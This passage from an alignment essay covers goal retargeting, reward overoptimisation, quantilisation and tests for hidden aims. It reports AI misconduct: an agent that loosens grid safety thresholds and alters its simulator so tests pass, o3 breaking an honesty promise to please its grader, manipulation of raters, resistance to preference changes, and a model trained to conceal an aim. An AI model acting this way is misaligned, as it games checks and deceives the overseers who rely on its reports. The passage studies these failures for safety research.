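The proposal assumes that the concept is a natural abstraction and that the network contains a search that designers can redirect. Wentworth's evidence for such searches comes from people. He lists tasks that one man handled over a couple of years, including resolving neighbours' complaints about a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The man must have a general ability he can apply to almost any goal. Wentworth adds that most people mostly act from habit, and that someone whose search had a single fixed target would be quite different from a normal human.

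Wentworth leaves several problems open. If the network contains no ready-made concept for the target, the designers will have to compose one from the concepts it does have. They may also have to redirect the search repeatedly as it forms during training. They also have to choose a good target, and he guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in a network's terms than "human values". He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The pointer resolution problem* makes the related objection that even if the network has concepts corresponding to what people care about, they may be very fuzzy.

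One reader doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a search, because searching is inefficient compared with heuristics, the shortcuts a system learns for particular problems. No network can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might generate ten and choose the best, but then the result depends mostly on which ten it generated. If all ten of the robot's plans are ways of arranging cushions, a better goal for choosing among them won't produce a handrail.

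Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment more than the goal. In a maze, a program can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, and this works wherever the exit is. Another reader gave the counterexample of Stockfish, a chess program whose shortcuts are specialised for winning. Those shortcuts and its endgame tables would be useless to someone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns. A system redirected to human values might therefore pursue them much less skilfully than it pursued its old goal. That would matter most if it had to compete with systems that nobody had redirected.

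The discussion also made clear that Wentworth would replace the goal of only the outermost search, which calls the others. To fit a handrail, the robot has to search for a solid piece of wall and then for a drill to fix the rail there. If the designers gave each of these searches the father's wishes as its goal, the robot would never find the drill. The reader who had doubted that the search would exist accepted that this could plausibly work in a system built that way, but still expected real systems to rely mostly on what they had learned about their own domains.

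### Editing goals and plans in small networks

Researchers have partly redirected a learned goal in a network that solves mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. The agent apparently had at least two goals, and its surroundings helped determine which one it followed.

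The researchers found that 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to a map of the maze. To check what the 11 channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

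They then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure their control over each square, they took the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ* of the moves on the direct path to it and calculated the geometric mean:

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are for a single step, so at 0.695 the agent would follow a ten-step path exactly only about 3% of the time, though it could wander and still arrive. The edits were less effective at steering the agent to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't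 found. An edited robot might likewise keep pursuing tidiness alongside the new goal.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no explicit world model or built-in planning algorithm. It had three layers and ran through them three times before every move.

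The researchers trained linear probes to read, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, which the researchers interpreted as the agent's plan. They could see the agent form this plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and give up an appealing route when it proved impossible. By changing the activations, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out other plans.

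This is good evidence that training can produce a search nobody programmed, as Wentworth's proposal requires. But the concepts Bush and colleagues found are specific to squares and boxes, and they appear in all three layers. The researchers changed the agent's plans but not its goal. The proposal also needs an input where designers could replace "boxes on targets" with another goal, and the experiment doesn't show that the agent has such an input.

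### A goal written in the instructions

If a language-model agent plans towards goals stated in text, its designers can write the goal down. For example, they can tell it to make sure that the father has what he wants, and to tidy the house if that doesn't conflict. The agent interprets the instruction using everything the model has learned about fathers, pride and stairs, so the designers don't have to locate the concept in the network.

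The method relies on the written goal determining what the agent does. But tendencies that the model acquired in training also affect its behavior, and developers can't yet count on it to follow instructions that conflict with them.

The agent may also misunderstand the goal. Herd thinks language models understand an instruction to let a particular team shut them down for adjustments better than they understand human flourishing in every context. He therefore finds it attractive to tell an agent to do what its user means and to check with the user, which lets people correct it. Such a goal is easier to understand, but the agent still has to follow it when another plan looks better.

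### Selecting goals through training

Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but Herd excludes it from his class of proposals because the principles affect the assistant only through reinforcement learning. Training on a principle of respecting people's independence might produce a system that values the father's independence or one that is good at sounding respectful. The designers who write the principle don't choose which of these goals the system forms.

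A reader of Herd's proposal objected that ordinary preference training may also select goals from what a model has learned. A model trained on human writing can imitate many kinds of speaker, and training it on people's ratings may largely select one of them. Alternatively, reward may lock in the habits that come most naturally to the system, which depend on what it learns first. The reader said both ideas probably need caveats.

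The experiments on emergent misalignment partly support the objection. Narrow training on bad advice seems to have strengthened a persona that the models already contained. If so, training on good advice may strengthen a considerate persona in the same way, and Herd's distinction between creating goals and selecting them is less sharp than it looks. An engineer who edits a value function can still examine the concept before the system acts on it, whereas someone who trains on ratings discovers afterwards what the training has selected. But this advantage depends on identifying concepts reliably, and researchers in the maze experiment missed some of the ways the network tracked something as simple as cheese.

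### The preferences a language model already has

A language model may have preferences that nobody deliberately gave it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such preferences in 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

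Then they tested whether a single set of scores could account for a model's choices. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*, which allows for inconsistent answers:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. Suppose the handrail has an average of 1, the tidy cushions have an average of 0, and both have a variance of ½. The number in brackets is then 1, so the model should choose the handrail about 84% of the time.

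For GPT-4o, the fitted scores predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. In larger models, linear probes could predict an outcome's utility from the activations. Consistent answers to hypothetical questions could come from a stable idea of what an assistant ought to say, so they don't show that a model will act on these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and found that larger models more often chose the option with the highest utility.

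Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have written down. When asked directly, models denied valuing some groups' lives above others, but their choices between pairs of outcomes implied that they did. Larger models were also less likely to accept big changes to their preferences, which fits the earlier argument that a planner judges a new goal by its current goal.

The researchers then tried to replace one model's preferences. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members based on profiles from the US census, and recorded its choices. Then they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answers in the same proportions. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. The assembly's views may not match those of real citizens, since Peng and colleagues found that simulated people often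 misrepresent the individuals they are based on.

The new preferences were only loosely related to what the model chose when it could answer freely. It picked its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards. A robot trained this way might say it preferred a house with a handrail but still spend the week working on the cushions rather than the handrail.

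## Stopping the planner from exploiting errors in the model

A learned scorer can score nearly every plan that people usually consider accurately and still give its highest score to a harmful one. Suppose the designers test the robot's scorer on a thousand ordinary household plans and find only small errors. They still know little about the one plan in a million that the scorer overrates most. A person would probably never think of that plan, but a planner that searches widely for high scores is likely to choose it.

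*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a system that has three possible outputs. It produces A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a learned reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward correctly ranks A above B, so it looks reliable on 98% of what the system produces, but it scores C, the least acceptable output, highest.

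Best-of-*n* sampling means generating *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. A single output has an average acceptability of 0.74. With four outputs, the one kept averages 0.84, because the four usually include an A and rarely a C. With 100, the one kept averages only 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one is a C. Much of the evidence on Goodhart's law comes from best-of-*n* sampling, since researchers can make the search more thorough just by raising *n*.

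### How much of a high score is error

Suppose each of the robot's possible plans has a true value *v*, which is how well it would give the father what he wants, and the scorer adds an error *ε*. Both are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score *u* = *v* + *ε* has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 plans has an expected score of 2.508 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

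To find its true value, the designers need to know how much of a high score comes from *v*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both averages at 0, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\, u = \frac{u}{2}$$

Value and error vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the score.

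| Plans searched | Expected score of the winner | Its expected true value | True value with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score of the plan the planner chooses is always higher than the plan's actual value, and the gap widens as the planner searches further. But the chosen plan also keeps getting better. If all errors were like this, designers could correct for them by halving every score, and a longer search would still be worthwhile.

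### When large errors are more common than large values

The calculation changes if the errors have heavier tails than the true values, so that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values. Suppose *v* is still a standard normal variable, but the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. A plan could score 20 with an error of about 20 and an ordinary value, or with an error of 15 and a value of 5. An error above 15 is only about 2.4 times as likely as an error above 20, while a value above 5 occurs in about one plan in 3.5 million. Almost every plan that scores 20 therefore has an ordinary value.

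For a high threshold *t*, the chance that a plan of true value *v* scores at least *t* is 1/(*t* − *v*)³, which is roughly (1 + 3*v*/*t*)/*t*³. Weighting the true values by this chance shows that plans reaching the threshold have an average true value of about 3/*t*, which shrinks as the threshold rises. The average is about 1.3 among plans that score at least 3 (roughly the top tenth), 0.15 among those that score at least 20 (about one in 8,000), and 0.03 among those that score at least 100 (one in a million), which is hardly better than picking a plan at random.

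*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this more generally. Suppose a plan's true value and the error in its estimated value are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of plans estimated to be above a threshold approaches the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, that average instead rises without limit.

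Real values usually do have an upper limit, since the father can only be so safe on the stairs. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what best-of-n sampling does in that case as n grows. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen plan keeps rising towards the maximum. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off above the average. With even heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average.

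The outcome can be worse than that if the scorer makes its largest errors on bad plans. Suppose good plans are worth 1 and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while bad plans are worth −1 and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. To score at least 6, a good plan needs an error of at least 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million plans. A bad plan needs an error of at least 7, which is only 2.3 standard deviations and happens about once in a hundred plans. A wide search will then nearly always select a bad plan, even though every error is normally distributed. A household scorer could plausibly fail this way, because its training examples would mostly come from people who were trying to help.

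### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for such an experiment, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

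They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the peak would come when choosing from about 1,400 answers. The researchers had settled on this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

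Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The calculation with normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it predicts that more search always helps. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

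*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

More recent work has asked how much search a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For a simplified model of the problem, they proved that

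$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *σ* is the spread of true values, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise this limit, so designers should increase *K* only as fast as the logarithm of their data.

In the experiments, the highest gold score rose in line with the square root of log *M*, which increases by only about 40% as the number of comparisons, *M*, goes from 600 to 300,000. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

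Over-optimisation is more common in some settings than in others. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that choose among outputs. Gui and colleagues found over-optimisation rare within the range they could test. They examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, with 32 answers to each request and a known correct result. In six pairings, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as there was any choice, and the worst of them lost 17.1 points.

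These figures only cover searches through up to 32 answers, and a flaw in the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until the search covers about a thousand. A scorer can also have a flaw that doesn't show up in its average accuracy. In one of the researchers' simulations, the search failed even though the scorer ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time. On the real tasks, though, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted trouble about as well as their own measure of the top scores.

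### People modelled as impossible to manipulate

The experiments with gold models leave out raters' errors in judgement because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth. A robot that learns from people also has to account for how its own actions can change what they say.

In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner describes how a planner could exploit an error in the model. If an AI's model of people assumes that nobody can manipulate them, an AI that thoroughly maximises what they seem to want will be extremely manipulative. It will treat their high ratings as proof that they love being deceived, since its model contains no other explanation for them.

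Suppose the father's rating of a plan is *r* = *w* + *m*, where *w* is how well the plan serves him and *m* is the effect of any pressure on his judgement. The robot's model leaves out *m*, so it treats *r* as a measure of *w*. Fitting a handrail serves him well, and he rates it 6. The robot could instead frighten him about the stairs until he is grateful to be kept on the ground floor. This does nothing for him, but he rates it 9. According to the model, the frightening plan serves him better, so the planner chooses it. More ratings don't correct the mistake, because he keeps giving that plan a 9.

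This is a case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, in which a wrong account of how a person's wants lead to his behaviour produces wrong conclusions about what he wants. Testing can easily miss this error, because in ordinary life few people study the father closely enough to put much pressure on him, so *m* is usually small. Planning by the present scorer does not prevent the error, because a scorer that learned from such ratings already gives the frightening plan a 9.

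The error grows as the robot gets better at predicting people, because it can then find plans with a larger *m*. In the calculation with normal variables, raising the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 3 reduces true value's share of the score from a half to a tenth. The true value of the best-scoring of 10,000 plans then falls from 2.72 to 1.22.

The obvious fix is to include *m* in the model and subtract it, but this requires a way to tell manipulation from other influences. The daughter might change her father's mind about a handrail by explaining that it would let him go on living at home. The robot might change his mind by mentioning a neighbour's broken hip when he is tired. To call only the robot's influence manipulation, someone has to decide that the father's resulting approval doesn't count, even though it was sincere.

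Steiner argues that such decisions depend on what people want to want, as when an addict wishes he didn't want the drug, and on how they want others to model them. He therefore doubts that designers can avoid manipulation without solving much of the problem of learning values. They could forbid particular tricks, but he expects other shortcuts in modelling people to cause similar trouble, and fixing them one by one could take longer than solving the whole problem.

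Experiments support parts of this argument. In an early example, training rewarded a simulated robot hand for misleading its raters by only appearing to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues cite this as a kind of over-optimisation that their own experiment couldn't detect. But the hand exploited the camera angle and didn't need to model its raters or change what they wanted. In the persuasion game, the researchers had told o3 to persuade. Neither result shows a planner turning to manipulation because its model of people left out their susceptibility to it, so that step still rests mainly on Steiner's reasoning.

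### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Designers can limit the damage from errors they haven't found by keeping the planner close to behaviour they already understand. The usual method in training language models is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *π* is the new behaviour, *π*₀ is the original behaviour and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Designers can also stop training early or limit the number of plans the system compares. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

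*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a very capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes needs some limit of this kind. In its example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be harmless, because even getting a software change accepted takes skill.

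They prove that, under certain conditions, unlimited optimisation of the score is safe only if the score contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. The amount is at least *D*/*p*, where *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome and *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If *p* is one in a million, the designers need something like a plan with a million alternatives, because they can't know in advance which safe outcome will be possible.

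The theorem's weakest assumption is that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. Someone who understands why the father wants a handrail can judge many unfamiliar houses. If Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, a system trained on human life may also start with much of the information the proof requires. The theorem therefore gives more reason to think that a score built from scratch would be dangerous than to think that every learned score would be.

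Marklund and colleagues also prove that for any amount of information, however small, some score and some limited degree of optimisation will do better than no optimisation. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that such a score exists, but the designers' own score may not qualify. They also acknowledge that limiting optimisation reduces what the system can achieve. A robot that stays close to what household robots usually do will seldom find an unusual but excellent way to make the stairs safe.

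A KL penalty can also fail to stop a robot from exploiting heavy-tailed errors. Suppose that one in a million of the robot's ordinary actions is scored a million points too high and is otherwise unremarkable. The robot could take this action once in every thousand decisions and behave normally the rest of the time. Its average score would rise by about 1,000, while its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour would be only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some behaviour has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. Training won't necessarily find such behaviour, and capping the score rules it out.

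The two reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed scores, though the evidence for one was somewhat ambiguous on random text. Light tails are reassuring about this failure, but less so about others. One of the two was Starling, and Gui and colleagues found that some reward models, including a Starling model of the same size, were harmful when used to choose code.

Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect, because it can't choose a rare action more than *n* times as often as the original system did. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n sampling avoids the severe failure that can occur when training with a KL penalty.

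Designers can loosen a limit on search if they keep collecting ratings as the system's behaviour changes, so that the reward model learns about the new plans. Gao and colleagues estimate that with *k* reward models, each covering an equal part of the distance *d*, the final gold score rises by *βd* log *k*. Going from one reward model to two therefore raises the score as much as going from two to four. Fresh ratings don't help with manipulation, because they come from people the system may already have influenced.

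### Several scorers, and questions when they disagree

Designers can also train several scorers and have the planner judge each plan pessimistically, for example by its lowest score. Suppose three scorers give the handrail 6, 5 and 7, and the frightening plan 9, 9 and 1. The frightening plan has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, but a planner that compares lowest scores chooses the handrail, because its lowest score is 5 and the frightening plan's is 1.

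Even averaging the scores helps when the scorers' errors are independent. With four scorers, the variance of the average error falls from 1 to ¼, so true value accounts for 80% of the variance in the score. The best-scoring of 100 plans then has an expected true value of 2.24 instead of 1.77. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining scorers and using pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. But if all the scorers were trained on the daughter's ratings, they may reproduce her mistakes, which averaging won't remove. If every scorer is built on the assumption that people can't be manipulated, all of them will give the frightening plan a 9.

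A pessimistic planner also rejects good plans because they are unfamiliar. A handrail in dark wood might score 9, 8 and 2 because one scorer was trained on nothing like it. The planner would then choose the plain rail, which the father likes less.

Instead of rejecting a disputed plan, the robot can ask about it. If it asks whenever the scores differ by more than 3, it will check with the family about both the dark rail and the frightening plan, and their answers will distinguish the two. This takes more of the family's time as the planner searches more plans, because the highest-scoring plans are often ones that some scorer has overrated. The robot also has to describe the plan fairly, because if the planner picks the wording most likely to win approval, asking gives it another way to manipulate the family.

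Steiner points to delegative reinforcement learning, in which the system hands some decisions to its supervisors. It can learn what they want even from a rather unreliable reward, as long as they never walk into a trap, a situation that does permanent harm. The father might walk into one by refusing a rail and then breaking his hip.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

Quantilisation limits harm even when no one knows where the scorer's errors are. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem is a system that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

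A quantiliser starts with a base distribution *P* over plans, such as the plans that human helpers would make. It ranks the plans by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability *q* under *P*. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to *P*. With *q* = 0.01, the robot picks from the top 1% of plans that helpers would make, as judged by the scorer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition.

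Let *Q(a)* be the probability that the quantiliser picks plan *a*, and let *c(a)* be the harm the plan does, which is never negative. A plan that stays in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other plan drops to zero. So *Q(a)* is never more than *P(a)*/*q*, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

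If ordinary plans have an expected harm of 0.001, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.1. It reaches that limit only if all the harm comes from plans in the top 1%. The proof assumes nothing about the tails of the errors or whether they are independent of true value, so it also covers a scorer that gives manipulative plans high scores, as long as *c* counts manipulation as harm and ordinary helpers seldom manipulate.

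Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar limit. It makes no plan more than *n* times as likely, so it multiplies expected harm by at most *n*. The following comparison of the rules again assumes that value and error are independent standard normal variables.

| How the robot chooses | Expected true value | Most that expected harm can multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 0 | 1 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 10 |
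| At random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 100 |
| Best of 100 | 1.77 | 100 |
| Best of 10,000 | 2.72 | 10,000 |

With well-behaved errors, choosing from the top 1% loses about 0.84 in true value compared with choosing the best of 10,000, but makes the limit on harm a hundred times stricter. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, a plan chosen at random from roughly the top tenth was worth about 1.3 on average, while the plans that an exhaustive search would find were worth almost nothing.

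The limit depends on the expected harm under the base distribution, so it can still be too high. If the harm is losing a life, an expected harm of 0.1 is far too much. Repeated choices can also weaken the limit. If harm depends on how two choices combine, and the robot quantilises each one separately with *q* = 0.01, expected harm can grow by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Quantilising the whole sequence as one plan restores the factor of 100, but the robot then has to sample whole sequences as people would produce them, which is harder.

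The same factor of 1/*q* limits how often the robot can choose something good. Suppose that only one in a thousand of the helpers' plans includes fitting a handrail, and that the scorer correctly ranks all of those plans at the top. With *q* = 0.01, the robot will fit the handrail one time in ten. For the robot to fit it every time, the designers would have to lower *q* to 0.001 and accept a limit on harm ten times looser, or start with helpers who include handrails more often.

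## Checking the link and keeping it as the system learns

Designers can test the link by changing what the father wants and checking whether the robot's plan changes to match. Seeing the robot install the handrail is weak evidence, because a robot that only wanted the daughter's praise would install it too.

### Changing only what someone wants

The designers write two versions of a scenario with the same stairs, tools and request from the daughter. In one, the father has told a friend that he would love something to hold on to. In the other, he has told the friend that a rail would make him feel like a patient and that he would rather sleep downstairs. For each version, the designers record how the robot predicts he would react to a rail and which plan it chooses. If the prediction changes but the plan doesn't, the robot may not be using the prediction to plan. Unlike editing a single representation,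 this tests the whole system and requires no access to the network's internals.

The designers should ask for the prediction and the plan in separate runs, because the first question can act as a reminder. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports that, on one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised people's mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, worse than guessing between the two options. When the prompt reminded it of the person's mental state, it predicted the behaviour correctly 63.2% of the time.

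Suppose that the designers write 100 such pairs, and that the robot's forecast changes in 95 of them and its plan in 60. (These figures are invented.) The totals don't fully determine how the changes overlap:

| | Plan changed | Plan stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast changed | 55 to 60 | 35 to 40 |
| Forecast stayed the same | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

In at least 35 pairs, then, the robot detected that the wish was different but did not change its plan. With only 100 pairs, the gap of 35 is uncertain by about ten points either way.

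Some of the 60 changes may also be luck, since a planner that samples its plans can give two answers to the same question. To measure this, the designers run identical scenarios twice. If the plan differs in 20 of 100 identical pairs, and *r* is the share of the original pairs in which the plan really depends on the wish, then

$$r + 0.2(1 - r) = 0.6, \qquad r = 0.5$$

The wish affected only about 50 plans, so the true gap is nearer 45.

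The gap may also overstate the fault, because a good plan doesn't always depend on the wish. If neither wall can hold a rail, the robot should leave the stairs alone whatever the father wants. *PairPref* (2026) uses such cases to test assistants that remember their users' preferences. It keeps the preference and the request fixed and varies the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one version but not in the other. For example, the father may like the hall lamp off in the evening, but the robot should leave it on while a plumber is working there. The test also checks whether a reply that departs from the preference acknowledges doing so. In the handrail test, people could mark beforehand the pairs in which one plan is best under both wishes. If there are 25 of these, and the robot rightly kept its plan in all of them, only 10 to 15 unchanged plans need another explanation.

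The robot may have failed to apply what it knew, or its planner may score something else. A reminder helps to tell which. If mentioning the father's wish just before the robot plans raises the 60 to 85, much of the problem was probably that the robot wasn't applying what it knew. If the reminder has no effect and the robot keeps choosing whichever plan leaves the house tidiest, its planner is probably still scoring tidiness. But a reminder can also work by hinting at what the designers want, and help with one use of knowledge may not carry over to another. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap*, worked examples raised Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

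Even a robot that scored only tidiness would change some of its plans, because the father's wishes affect where he will walk and what he will leave lying about. In the persuasion game, o3 used the bot's values in a similar way. So a result of 60 doesn't mean that the robot is 60% of the way to acting for the father, and the designers have to check that each new plan gives him what the new wish calls for.

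### A robot that wants a good rating

A robot that plans for the daughter's approval could pass even this stricter test. She wants her father to be happy, so when his wish changes, the plan that will please her usually changes in the same way. To tell the two aims apart, the designers need scenarios in which she is wrong about what he wants.

| Father wants a rail | Daughter thinks he does | Plan that serves him | Plan that pleases her |
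|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fit it | Fit it |
| No | No | Leave the stairs | Leave the stairs |
| Yes | No | Fit it | Leave the stairs |
| No | Yes | Leave the stairs | Fit it |

Pairs that switch between the first two rows would not show which aim the robot has, even if there were a thousand of them. The last two rows separate the aims, but only if the robot believes the daughter is judging it. A robot that wants approval will serve the father perfectly if it works out that the designers are scoring the test for loyalty to him.

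In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. When they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

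Instead, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing. At first they described only the grader's preference, and the results were ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So they trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader *G* prefers *f* and another party *D*, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If *R* is how often a copy does *f*, the measure is

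$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

Researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished work and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In the formula's units, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 between the early and late versions. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its choices between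 other parties changed comparatively little.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks the method identified the right party each time. But on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had read, and the documents may favour one party in ways nobody noticed. The method also measures a tendency on particular tasks, so a model that follows its grader when it writes code may behave differently when it advises a family. Even so, the o3 result is strong evidence that good behaviour can depend on a belief about what earns reward, which the checks in the first two rows of the table can't detect.

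### Audits for hidden aims

Designers can test for an aim such as tidiness or approval once they have thought of it. In an audit, investigators look for aims they haven't been told about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up such an audit as a game. They gave a model a hidden aim much like that of the model that added chocolate to recipes, partly by training it on documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, and then trained it to conceal the aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

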